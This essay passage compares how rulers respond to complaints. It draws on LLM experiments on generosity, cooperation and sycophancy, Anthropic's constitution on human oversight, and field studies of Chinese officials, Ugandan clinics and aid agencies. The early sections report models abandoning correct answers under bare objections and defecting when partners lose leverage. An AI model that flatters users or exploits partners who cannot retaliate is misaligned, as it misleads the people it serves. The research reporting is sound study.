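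### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes them less generous. They compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, with one model in each pair built to reason at length. Each model played 100 times, starting with 100 points while its partner had none.

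| Model without long reasoning | Average gift | Reasoning version | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | o1 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | The same, with extended thinking | 32.1 |

All four reasoning versions gave less, though still about as much as people do, or more. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 of its games, and its average and spread are consistent with giving exactly half in the other 84. DeepSeek-R1 gave close to 28 points nearly every time. The prompt said that future interaction was uncertain, so the possibility of later repayment might have influenced how much a model gave.

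Reasoning models may give less because they adopt a goal when nobody has given them one. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models that think before answering default to maximizing expected gains. If such a model reads that it will earn whatever points it keeps, it could easily conclude that it is supposed to earn a lot of them.

More recently, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the cooperation games, where the group does best if everyone cooperates but each player is tempted not to, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than reasoning ability did, so the results don't support a simple rule that more reasoning means less kindness.

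In the final round of these games, players have no leverage over their partners, because they can't retaliate afterward. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Its rate had started near 100 percent, but much of the decline may have been retaliation, since some of its opponents were simple programs that always defected, and it rarely cooperated with anyone who had just defected. The figures are rough, because the newest models met each opponent only once per game. Still, they suggest that two models that treat a partner similarly while it has leverage can differ sharply in how they treat it once it has none.

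Cooperation also changed between model versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 percent to 57 percent. If an AI ruler ran on such a model, a routine upgrade could change how it treated people.

### Written pleas

Andreoni and Rao's test compared recipients who may ask with recipients who may not, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it with a model as the dictator. The closest test is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models $10,000 at a time to divide among people who had written to ask for help with rent, medical bills or education.

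The appeals gave different reasons for the same need. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had made a bad choice, such as quitting a job in the hope of a better one. Those who had made a bad choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem such as drinking. People who added that they had started treatment received $795 more.

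The content of a plea affects how these models respond. But the rent was equally overdue in every version, and the models were responding to blame, much as people do. A ruler that cared only about the size of the harm would ignore the drinking, unless it affected whether the money would help.

The models in this test had nothing to lose by giving, since all the money went to one applicant or another. Every applicant asked for money, so the test cannot show what difference asking made. Some models may also have recognized that they were being tested. When appeals differed only in the applicants' names, most models divided the money equally every time. When Lukk hid the comparison among varied stories, the average gap between white applicants and other groups grew from $36 to $121.

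People can also show distress without describing it, and the newer models seem to respond little to such displays. In the repeated games in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the emotion a partner displayed had no overall effect on how much Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated. The partner's strategy, which is a form of leverage in repeated games, had a large effect. The models cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with extortionate ones.

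### Bare objections

Far more experiments deal with a user who simply objects. A model answers a question, a scripted message says the answer is wrong without giving a reason, and the model answers again. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports rates ranging from less than 1 percent to 39 percent for three small models.

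Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer after a user objects, and they usually treat it as a fault. But changing an answer can also correct a mistake, so Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both helpful and harmful changes. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice exam questions, objected to every answer, right or wrong, and let the model write a reply before choosing again.

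When that reply was limited to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent. At the higher limit, it started with 660 right answers out of 1,000, then corrected about 147 of the 340 wrong ones and abandoned about 90 of the right ones, a net gain of 57.

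Lee derives a general rule from this arithmetic. If a model is right a fraction *a* of the time, corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and abandons a fraction *k* of its right answers, then objections change its accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is about 76 percent at Qwen3-4B's rates. Above that, the model loses more right answers than it gains.

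The same rule shows why a ruler should not simply give way. Suppose a ruler has made 100 yes-or-no decisions and 90 are right. The table shows how many would be right after people objected, using Qwen3-4B's rates for a ruler that reconsiders.

| What the ruler does | People object to all 100 decisions | People object to the 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores every objection | 90 | 90 |
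| Gives way to every objection | 10 | 90 |
| Reconsiders after every objection | 82 | 93 |

Giving way to every objection does no better than ignoring them all, even when people object to every mistake and to only one in nine of the good decisions, because it fixes ten errors and creates ten others. If people learn that any objection succeeds, they have reason to object to whatever they dislike, which pushes the ruler towards the disastrous results in the middle column. Reconsidering helps when objections fall mostly on real mistakes and the ruler can tell some of its good decisions from its bad ones.

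This ability is hard to improve through outside intervention. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to make it keep its answers, the model stopped abandoning right answers altogether, but its correction rate fell from 14 percent to under 2 percent.

Some of the improvement in Lee's experiment may have come from the reasoning alone. The models gave their first answer without reasoning, and Lee reports no comparison in which they had the same room to reason but received no objection.

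### Correcting an answer and caving in

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) dealt with this by replaying every conversation with the objection deleted. They tested eleven leading models, all on short moral dilemmas and some also on arithmetic problems.

In arithmetic, two Anthropic models responded in nearly opposite ways when a user said fairly confidently that the opposite answer was right, though a simple count of changed answers would make both look compliant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the sum. It showed its working in 15 percent of replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91 percent under most of the civil objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of those reworked replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98 percent of the replies in which it showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

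Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 wrong answers, some bare and some with a full derivation that contained one error. When a user disputed an answer, the model gave it up 29 to 41 percentage points less often if it came with a derivation. Similarly, a language model in power that had written long reasons for a bad policy might be less likely to drop it when citizens objected.

On the moral dilemmas, the newer models differed widely in how much they gave way to the user. Claude Opus 5 did not give way either when the user stated the opposite opinion or when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4 points more often when the user just questioned the answer. For GPT-5 mini, the increases were 38 and 5 points. Most models gave way far more on dilemmas where their own answers had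 varied between runs, as they should according to the off-switch models. But Sonnet 5 also gave way on some dilemmas where it had given the same answer in all 21 runs.

Since these dilemmas have no agreed answers, Opus 5's firmness could reflect good judgment or a failure to respond to reasons. Telling which would require giving the model a reason to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes this approach, separately counting the right answers a model drops when a user merely pushes back and the wrong answers it corrects when a user supplies evidence.

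### Why models listen to people who can't punish them

The user in these experiments has no leverage over the model. Huang and Zhang sent each request separately, so a model that kept its answer lost nothing later. The objection also contained no facts about the problem. When Sonnet 4.6 redid its calculations, it was responding to the kind of message Rasmusen described, which only asks the listener to look again. The model responded even though the user had no leverage, and in this case that corrected errors.

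Leverage may still have produced the habit. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Lee cites earlier work that links sycophancy to this kind of training. Customers can also switch to a rival. A model may have learned to please people whose approval its developer needed, and still do so in conversations where nobody's approval matters. It is unclear whether the habit would last if the model kept learning while it ruled and nothing in its training rewarded listening.

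A chatbot's user is also more like its employer than someone it rules. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), models talked to each other in higher- and lower-status roles, and those in the lower-status role were more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Experiments with users may therefore overstate how responsive a model would be to petitioners if its role outranked theirs.

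None of these models ruled anyone. The longest of Affonso's games lasted twenty rounds, and no model faced years of complaints from the same people about the same decision.

### What Anthropic asks for in writing

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Anthropic reasons that imperfect training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that the model can't detect.

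Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. This is closer to Nayebi's proposal, which makes deference an aim in itself, than to the off-switch game, in which the AI defers less as it becomes more certain. Claude may still object, which Hirschman would call voice, and it may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, which is a limited form of exit. It may not revolt, whether by lying, sabotaging the work or resisting being shut down.

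When people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes decide by default. A citizen who objected to something Claude was doing would have no veto under this form of oversight and would have to persuade Claude or Anthropic.

In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic observes that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and that this check could disappear if AI did their work. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals would restore some of the check on a ruler whose forces would otherwise obey every order. But citizens would have no direct control over this check, which would depend on the AI systems and the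 company that trains them.

A written aim is evidence of what a developer wants, but a model's behavior has to be measured separately. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which come from the same company, reacted quite differently to the same objections. None of the experiments described here included a request to help seize power, so they can't show whether Claude would refuse one. The constitution covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use. It does not bind other developers, so a ruler who wanted a more obedient model could use another developer's or train one.

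## Field experiments on complaints to Chinese officials

Local officials in China hold power over people who cannot vote them out. Two research teams tested how these officials respond by sending thousands of complaints and randomly varying the wording or the channel. Because the variation was random, differences in the responses should come from the wording or the channel.

### One request in four versions

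In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) studied what makes a county government answer a request. A 2007 ordinance required counties to be more open, and most set up a website with a forum for questions and complaints. Chen and colleagues posted a request on 2,103 of these forums, covering 73 percent of all counties.

The writer was an invented man with a common name. He said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had to support his sick mother and a son at school. His residential committee had told him he did not qualify for *Dibao*, a cash benefit for people on very low incomes. He asked the county to help him get it.

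Each county received one of four versions. The first was the plain request. In the second, the man added that people around him had the same trouble and that, if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the third, he said he would have to report the problem to higher-level officials. In the fourth, he said he was a long-standing member of the Communist Party and had always followed its leadership.

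| What the request added | Counties that replied | Replied in public | Gave detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| A hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| A threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| A claim of Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Most people who commented on the design beforehand had thought the hint was too mild to have any effect.

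About a third of counties replied to a man whose request contained no threat. Goodwill may explain this, but the staff who handle these forums are also evaluated on how quickly and fully they deal with requests, and county leaders usually receive regular summaries of the complaints. Staff therefore take some risk if they ignore a request, even one without a threat.

The claim of loyalty added 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The effect was not statistically significant, but loyalty may have helped a little, and it did help in counties whose forums were active. Anyone could type such a claim and no official could easily check it, so it differs from the attachment that Hirschman called loyalty. It also suggested that the writer was unlikely to make trouble. In the game of Clark and colleagues, a citizen who will stay whatever happens has no influence and does best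 to hide that she will stay. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the weak effect: a Party member who has to ask for welfare on a public forum is probably not much of an insider.

The 8-point effect of threatening to tell superiors is clearer evidence that officials respond to pressure than the effect of hinting at collective action. The man who hinted at collective action also reported that other families nearby were poor and could not get the benefit. A well-meaning county with no fear of protest might take that as a sign that its welfare office was making a wider mistake. The threat to tell superiors contained no information about anyone's need.

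Officials' decisions to reply publicly or privately are ambiguous in the same way. They made 76 percent of their replies public when the man hinted at collective action, compared with 66 percent for the plain request and 64 percent when he threatened to complain to higher authorities. Chen and colleagues think officials wanted to reassure everyone who might join in, but preferred to reply privately to a complaint that could embarrass them with their superiors. But a public reply is also the sensible way to help several families who share a problem.

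Chen and colleagues measured only whether the county replied. They could not measure whether anyone got the benefit, because the family in the request was invented. Some counties gave the income limit and explained where to apply. Others replied only that the question was not specific enough. The threat to tell superiors produced more of these evasive answers as well as more useful ones, as one might expect from officials who mainly want to show that they have responded.

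Later work has used the same data. Wu, a Stanford researcher supervised by Xu, published a guide that replicates the core analyses from the original files. This checks the calculations but does not involve new requests to officials. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives lower reply rates for the same experiment, from 23 percent for the plain request to 31 percent for the hint of collective action, because it also counts the counties where the team could not post.

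### Telling regulators what they already knew

Officials in each county learned from the welfare request about a family they had never heard of. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied complaints that gave officials almost no new information. China automatically monitors the emissions of 24,620 large industrial plants, which produce more than 75 percent of its industrial emissions, and publishes the readings every hour. Local regulators and the public can both see when a plant breaks an emissions standard. Even so, more than a third of the plants broke a standard in 2019.

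From May to December 2020, the team checked the readings every day. When a plant exceeded its limit, a volunteer filed an appeal that pointed out the violation and asked for an investigation. By Blackwell's reasoning, a regulator learns nothing from a message it could have produced from its own data. This applies to nearly all of each appeal, so the regulator learned only that someone minded the violation.

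Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned the plants to three groups. The team made no complaints about the first group, which contained about a seventh of the plants. Volunteers complained about another seventh publicly on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. They complained about the rest privately, by sending the regulator a direct message on Weibo, using the official complaints website, calling the official hotline or telephoning the plant. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content.

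On an average day, about 94 of every 10,000 plants in the first group broke a standard. The estimates imply that private appeals lowered this number to about 71, a reduction of roughly 25 percent, and that public appeals lowered it to about 36, a reduction of more than 60 percent. These averages include plants that never broke a standard during the experiment and so never received an appeal. Public appeals also reduced the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 percent. The corresponding changes for private appeals were too small to distinguish from zero.

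The plants could cut their emissions quickly because almost all the large ones already had the equipment to do so. They had been switching some of it off to save energy. When they ran it properly, their emissions often fell below 40 percent of the limit.

Regulators had mostly tolerated the pollution by choice. In interviews, they said that local politicians, who could influence their careers, unofficially ordered them not to let regulation harm production or jobs. They also knew that a protest could end their careers. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals seem to have shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest over pollution.

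To test whether visibility mattered, the team hired a company to promote half of the public posts. The promoted posts averaged about 11 "likes" and "shares", while the others averaged fewer than one. Promotion raised the chance of a reply by about 6 percentage points, or 40 percent, from a base of 15.5 percent. Replies to promoted posts were also about twice as long. Regulators documented an on-site investigation nearly 65 percent more often for promoted posts, from a base of about 7 percent.

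Ten likes pose little threat of unrest, and they could have worked by informing regulators how many people minded a violation. A regulator with goodwill might care more about a violation that bothers eleven people than about one that bothers a single volunteer. But Buntaine and colleagues also looked at ordinary citizens' complaints and found that, among equally severe violations, several private complaints had no more effect than one. If regulators were only counting how many people minded, the extra complaints should have had some effect. This comparison was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

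Heads of local environmental bureaus serve five-year terms, and most promotions in the bureaucracy come after an official has completed a term. Bureau heads in the last three years of a term, who had more reason to think about promotion, responded more to public appeals than those in the first two. Before the experiment, plants in the late-term heads' areas had tended to break the standards more often. This pattern is consistent with officials protecting growth while people are quiet and enforcing the rules once people might speak out.

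Buntaine and colleagues also checked whether regulators had just moved inspectors between plants. In some cities the team assigned 95 percent of plants to receive appeals if they broke a standard, and in others 70 percent. If inspectors had just been moved, plants without appeals should have polluted more in the 95 percent cities. There was no clear sign that they did, and sulfur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 percent lower in those cities, though that estimate is uncertain. The regulators seem to have had spare capacity to enforce the rules but no reason to use it.

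### What the private appeals show

The private appeals come closer to voice that only conveys information. Nobody else could see them on social media, and the standard wording contained no threat, yet violations fell by about a quarter. This doesn't necessarily mean that information accounts for that quarter and pressure for the rest of the 60 percent.

That division overstates the effect of information, because a private complaint could still get an official into trouble. Every level of government can see complaints made through the official website and hotline, so a regulator who ignores one leaves a record that a superior may read. At the two bureaus the team visited, internal rules also required staff to address every complaint that was accurate and identified a source of pollution. Staff who did so might have been obeying their employer rather than responding to the person who complained.

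Direct messages on Weibo did not go through the official complaints system, so they partly test whether private complaints work only because they leave a record there. If so, the messages should have done worse than complaints made through the website and hotline, but Buntaine and colleagues found no significant difference. However, regulators may have dealt with the messages because the senders could easily post the same complaints publicly. Estimates of the differences between the private channels were also imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for one of them.

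The telephone calls to plants are puzzling for a similar reason. Buntaine and colleagues could not show that complaining to the regulator worked better than complaining to the polluter, even though the polluter already knew it had switched off its own equipment. A caller could tell the plant only that someone was watching the readings and, presumably, might call the regulator next. The researchers doubt that firms care about such complaints unless they expect trouble from regulators.

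Buntaine and colleagues added a sentence to some of the Weibo appeals, threatening to go to a higher level of government if the regulator did not deal with the matter. The threat had no statistically significant effect on whether the regulator replied, how long the reply was or whether anyone inspected the plant. They infer that fear of the central government does not explain their main results.

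A similar threat added 8 points in the county experiment, but the two results may not conflict. In an earlier draft, the estimated effect on replies was an increase of about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 either way, so the effect could be as large as the one in the counties. If the results do differ, one possible explanation is that the threat to regulators was redundant. Superiors can already look up complaints on the official platform and read public posts, so regulators may have assumed their superiors were watching.

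A simple inequality, which comes from neither study, shows why the private result is so hard to interpret. Suppose an official gains *g* by leaving a polluter alone. Let *w* be the official's goodwill, *k* the harm to citizens as the official estimates it, *q* the chance that ignoring the problem will lead to punishment or unrest, and *F* what the official would lose if it did. The official acts when

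*wk* + *qF* ≥ *g*

Suppose *g* is 1, *w* is 0.05 and *F* is 20. Before anyone complains, the official estimates the harm at 8 and the chance of trouble at 1 percent. The left side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than *g*, so the official does nothing. A complaint raises the estimates to 10 and 3 percent. The left side rises to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than *g*, so the official sends an inspector.

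An official with nothing to fear would have stopped at 0.5 and left the plant alone. If the complaint had instead raised the estimate of harm to 20, goodwill alone would have led to an inspection. The researchers would see the same inspection in both cases. We therefore can't infer from the drop of a quarter how much private complaints would achieve if *q* were zero, which could be most of the effect or none of it.

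### Borrowing pressure from above

Citizens still had some leverage over the officials in both experiments. They could not vote the officials out, but a protest could give superiors a reason to hold back a promotion. Chen and colleagues add that officials may dislike unrest even when their careers are safe, because it makes their work harder and can drive away businesses from which corrupt officials take money.

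Pressure from superiors can substitute for pressure from citizens. The man asking for *Dibao* had no leverage over his county government, but he could threaten to complain to officials who did. Chen and colleagues describe citizens as part of the oversight system, because higher officials find lower ones hard to monitor and learn about them from complaints. Models of autocrats who tolerate criticism of their officials are based on the same idea. Communist governments in Europe also ran large complaint systems.

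This offers hope to people who have no power over the ruler or the ruler's officials. If the ruler wants officials to treat people decently, a complaint can threaten the official it names just by informing the ruler. A ruler with even a little goodwill could then restrain thousands of officials who have none, provided the officials expect the ruler to read the complaints and act on them.

But the arrangement depends on why the ruler wants to hear complaints. If the ruler collects them only to spot unrest early, officials will stop fearing them once unrest is no longer dangerous. Neither experiment can show what would happen then, because both tested officials in the lower and middle ranks, and the ruler has no superior who could receive complaints.

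UC Santa Barbara describes an earlier experiment by Buntaine and others on 160 rivers in Jiangsu province that were officially classed as "black and smelly". Local governments had reason to put output ahead of clean water, so their reports to the central government might have been inaccurate. Volunteer teams monitored half of the rivers for 15 months and sent the results to several levels of government, to the public, or to both.

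Water pollution fell when local and provincial authorities received the readings, but informing residents through posters had no detectable effect. Publicity therefore does not always reduce pollution, perhaps because residents who read a poster had no easy way to act on it. Since both levels of government received the readings, local officials may have cleaned up because of what they learned or because they knew the province had learned it too.

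*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) reports a national experiment that began in 2015 and randomly assigned city governments to different treatments. It found that transparency by local governments improved the management of air pollution. This supports the view that openness can change what governments do, but a more transparent city is easier for both its residents and its superiors to judge. The experiment is no better than the earlier ones at separating the effect of learning from the effect of pressure.

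### What a cleaner test would need

A test of information-only voice would have to vary the content of a complaint separately from the danger of ignoring it. Some officials would receive a complaint with new evidence of harm, such as a medical report about families near a plant, and others would receive one without it. Within each group, half would know that their superiors and the public could see the complaint, and half would be sure that nobody else could. If information works alone, the new evidence should change decisions even when nobody else can see the complaint.

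The complainants would also need to be unable to protest, go to the press or complain again elsewhere, and the officials would have to know this. Officials about to retire might be suitable, since they have no promotion to lose, though they could still worry about their pensions or reputations. The researchers would need to measure whether a family got its money or a plant cut its emissions, because a polite reply may take an official almost no effort.

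Even a very large experiment might miss a small effect. Suppose researchers divided 2,103 county forums equally among the four groups and found reply rates similar to those of Chen and colleagues. The margin of error for the effect of new evidence on officials who had nothing to fear would be about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could fail to detect an effect of 3 or 4 points. Arranging a channel that superiors could not read would be even harder. The government would probably have to approve it, and officials who knew that might not believe it was secret.

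## Clinics and aid agencies: complaints to bodies meant to serve the complainant

Public clinics and aid agencies exist to help the people who complain about them, unlike the Chinese environmental regulators, whose political superiors wanted them to protect production. People who use these services can rarely punish the provider, and their alternatives are usually poor. Someone with a sick child and one free clinic within walking distance is in much the same position as a citizen who has no leverage over a well-meaning ruler.

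The comparison with rulers is not exact. Nurses live near their patients and may care what they think. Health ministries and donors can also punish a clinic or an agency even when its users can't. And an organization may claim more goodwill than its staff feel.

### Report cards for village clinics

In the mid-2000s, about half the staff of rural public clinics in Uganda were absent on a typical day, and patients waited more than two hours on average (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*). Care was officially free, so a clinic lost no fees when a patient gave up and went home. Each clinic had a local oversight committee, but it could not discipline staff. Only district authorities could dismiss a health worker.

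In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested whether villagers could improve these clinics anyway. They randomly assigned 25 of 50 clinics to a program run by local organizations. Over three meetings, the organizers presented a report card that covered topics such as drug availability and compared the clinic with others and with national standards. Villagers and staff then agreed on a plan for fixing the problems and checking progress. The organizers returned six months later for a review.

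The program involved only a handful of meetings, but after a year staff were absent less often and the clinics treated 20 percent more outpatients. Deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison areas, although the first-year reduction is 26 percent in the 2017 paper. More than four years after the program began, with little further contact, child deaths were still 23 percent lower.

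*Power to the people?* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira 2016) reproduced the first-year results from the original data but found that some were fragile. Vaccination rates had been higher in the program's villages before it started, so the program probably did not raise them. The organizations that ran the meetings had also been active beforehand in 64 percent of the program's communities, compared with 48 percent of the others. After allowing for this, the paper estimated a fall in child deaths of 43 per 1,000, about 15 percent smaller than the original estimate, with a margin of error of about 64 either way. Björkman and Svensson objected that random assignment should already have balanced the groups, but it does so only on average, and with 50 clinics chance can leave them uneven. The improvements in staff behavior and clinic use held up better.

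A second experiment shows that the data mattered. In 2007 Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues added 25 clinics and held similar meetings at 13 of them, but without a report card. They found little effect on care or health. These meetings drew as many people and produced as many agreed actions, but participants mostly asked for things that others would have to provide, such as more money from higher authorities. Villagers with a report card concentrated on absences, opening hours and waiting times, which the staff could change themselves.

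People may therefore need information before they can make a useful complaint. A patient who finds no medicine at the clinic can't tell whether the government failed to send it or a nurse sold it. The comparison is a little rough because the second experiment was small and used different villages, but the researchers could rule out equal effects for several outcomes, including infant deaths.

### A larger trial with weaker results

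Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, repeated the program in Uganda on a larger scale about ten years later. They compared 187 clinics in 16 districts and followed 7,288 households. About 100 people attended the average village meeting, and about 50 then met the staff to agree on what each side would do. Organizers returned every six months.

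Twenty months after the first meetings, care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a patient from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Patient satisfaction rose by a similar amount, and clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. But villagers did not monitor the clinics more closely, staff did not feel more pressure, people did not use the clinics more, and child deaths did not fall. For most of these outcomes, the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

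Raffler and colleagues suggest that villagers did not bother to monitor the staff because they had no way to punish them. This may well explain the lack of pressure in their own trial, but not why the earlier program did better, since villagers had no power over the staff then either.

Superiors did have such power, and care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials came to the meetings, although villagers applied no more pressure there. Officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have favored clinics that were going to improve anyway, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, the finding fits the Chinese results, in which pressure from above was hard to separate from concern for the person complaining.

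Another explanation is that Uganda had become healthier. Raffler and colleagues compared six trials of similar programs, ordered here by how many children per 1,000 died before the age of five when each trial began.

| Trial | Child deaths per 1,000 births | Did citizens apply more pressure? | Did more people use clinics? | Did fewer children die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
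| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Reported both ways |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |

(For the Indian trial, the article's text mentions a fall in child deaths, but its summary table shows none.)

These places differ in many other ways, and six trials are too few to settle the matter. The 2014 trial provides some support, since the program reduced child deaths in the areas that had recorded any at the start. But the weak average result was not due to a lack of problems to fix, because on unannounced visits before the program the researchers found only 29 percent of the staff at work.

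The table also suggests that complaints may have had little to do with many of the lives saved in these programs. In Sierra Leone, fewer children died although citizens applied no more pressure, apparently because more families brought their children to the clinic. Parents learned that the clinic was worth the trip, and that could have been enough even if the staff learned nothing from them.

The first trial may also have overstated the effect by chance. Its estimate of lives saved was imprecise, and small trials that overstate an effect attract more attention than those that miss it. Chance and better health could both have contributed to the difference, and it is hard to say how much each did.

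The small improvement in care in the later trial is the result most relevant to information-only voice. Staff treated patients slightly better after seeing how their clinic compared with others, without any sign of pressure from villagers. Goodwill or professional pride could have caused this. But the biggest change was in the supply of drugs, and 88 percent of households said that staff selling drugs on the side was an important reason for poor care. Staff who steal medicine already know they are doing it, so if the program stopped some thefts, it probably did so by making them worry about getting caught.

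### Who hears complaints about aid

People who receive humanitarian aid have even less leverage over the provider, since most of the money comes from foreign governments they can't vote for. Agencies have nevertheless promised to consult recipients and answer their complaints. Ground Truth Solutions surveys people in crises to check whether agencies keep these promises.

Ground Truth Solutions (2021) found that 72 percent of aid recipients in the Central African Republic said agencies had consulted them, but only 38 percent felt their opinion had been taken into account. Only 26 percent knew how to give feedback or complain, and 36 percent of those who had complained received a response. If everyone who knew how to complain had done so, and agencies had answered at the same rate, about 9 percent of recipients would have received a response. The 36 percent response rate is close to the 32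 percent of Chinese county governments that replied to a plain request for welfare. The two figures come from very different methods, but they give no sign that a humanitarian mission makes an organization much better at replying.

A reply also doesn't mean that anything changed. *Feedback mechanisms in international assistance organizations*, an older review, describes an ideal system as one that both gathers feedback and tells people what came of it. The review found that few agencies' reports and websites mentioned such a system. Counts of programs that changed because of feedback would be better evidence than recipients' impressions. The 38 percent figure may be too high if agencies did what people wanted for other reasons, or too low if some recipients lost out to neighbors who had asked for something else.

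Recipients know things that agencies need to hear. In Mandoul, in southern Chad, only 16 percent of the people surveyed by Ground Truth Solutions (2022) thought aid went to those who needed it most. Many suspected that those choosing recipients favored people they knew. An agency trying to reach the poorest families would want to know whether this was true, but any local staff who were playing favorites would have a reason to hide it.

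People also stop talking when they think nobody is listening. Ground Truth Solutions studied ten crises for the UN's humanitarian office, and its report, *Listening is not enough* (2022), found that people often felt too powerless to try speaking up. "The only right we have is to receive," said a woman in Haiti. This resembles the babbling equilibrium in the cheap-talk models, in which neither side has a reason to start talking or listening.

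Trumanitarian's *Less of the same*, an interview with Sophie Tolstrup of Ground Truth Solutions, describes Chad as a whole as a positive exception, where communities feel respected and able to give feedback, though they still worry that aid does too little to help them support themselves. In Sudan, 75 percent had a negative view of how fairly agencies distributed aid, but people there have built a network of local Emergency Response Rooms that hand out cash and adapt quickly to what neighborhoods need. Setting up an alternative may get people more than complaining does, though it is hard without money.

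### The American aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cut most American humanitarian programs and closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run them. Other governments also made cuts. Worldwide humanitarian funding fell from a record $47.5 billion in 2022 to about $33.3 billion in 2025, when aid reached 64 million fewer people than the year before. These figures are from the research network ALNAP's 2026 *State of the Humanitarian System*, as reported in Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026). Need did not fall with funding. The numbers of people who had fled their homes or were short of food were more than double those of 2016, according to ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025).

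The goodwill calculation shows why recipients had so little chance of stopping this. Suppose a program costs a funder 1 and is worth 10 to the people it helps. A funder with goodwill of 0.15 counts that benefit as 1.5 and pays. If a new government has goodwill of 0.05, it counts the same benefit as 0.5 and stops. Recipients would not change its decision by proving that the program is worth 10 to them, because they would have to show that it was worth at least 20.

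Perhaps the new government cared as much as the old one but believed different facts. It defended the cuts by arguing that much of the aid was wasted and that it did not serve American interests. Recipients could have answered the charge of waste, since they knew whether the food had arrived. They could have said much less about American interests, except perhaps to warn of epidemics or migration. The cuts came too quickly for anyone to learn what their testimony could have done. The cuts are therefore good evidence that a funder can make such a decision without considering complaints at all, though only weak evidence that complaints fail when a funder considers them carefully.

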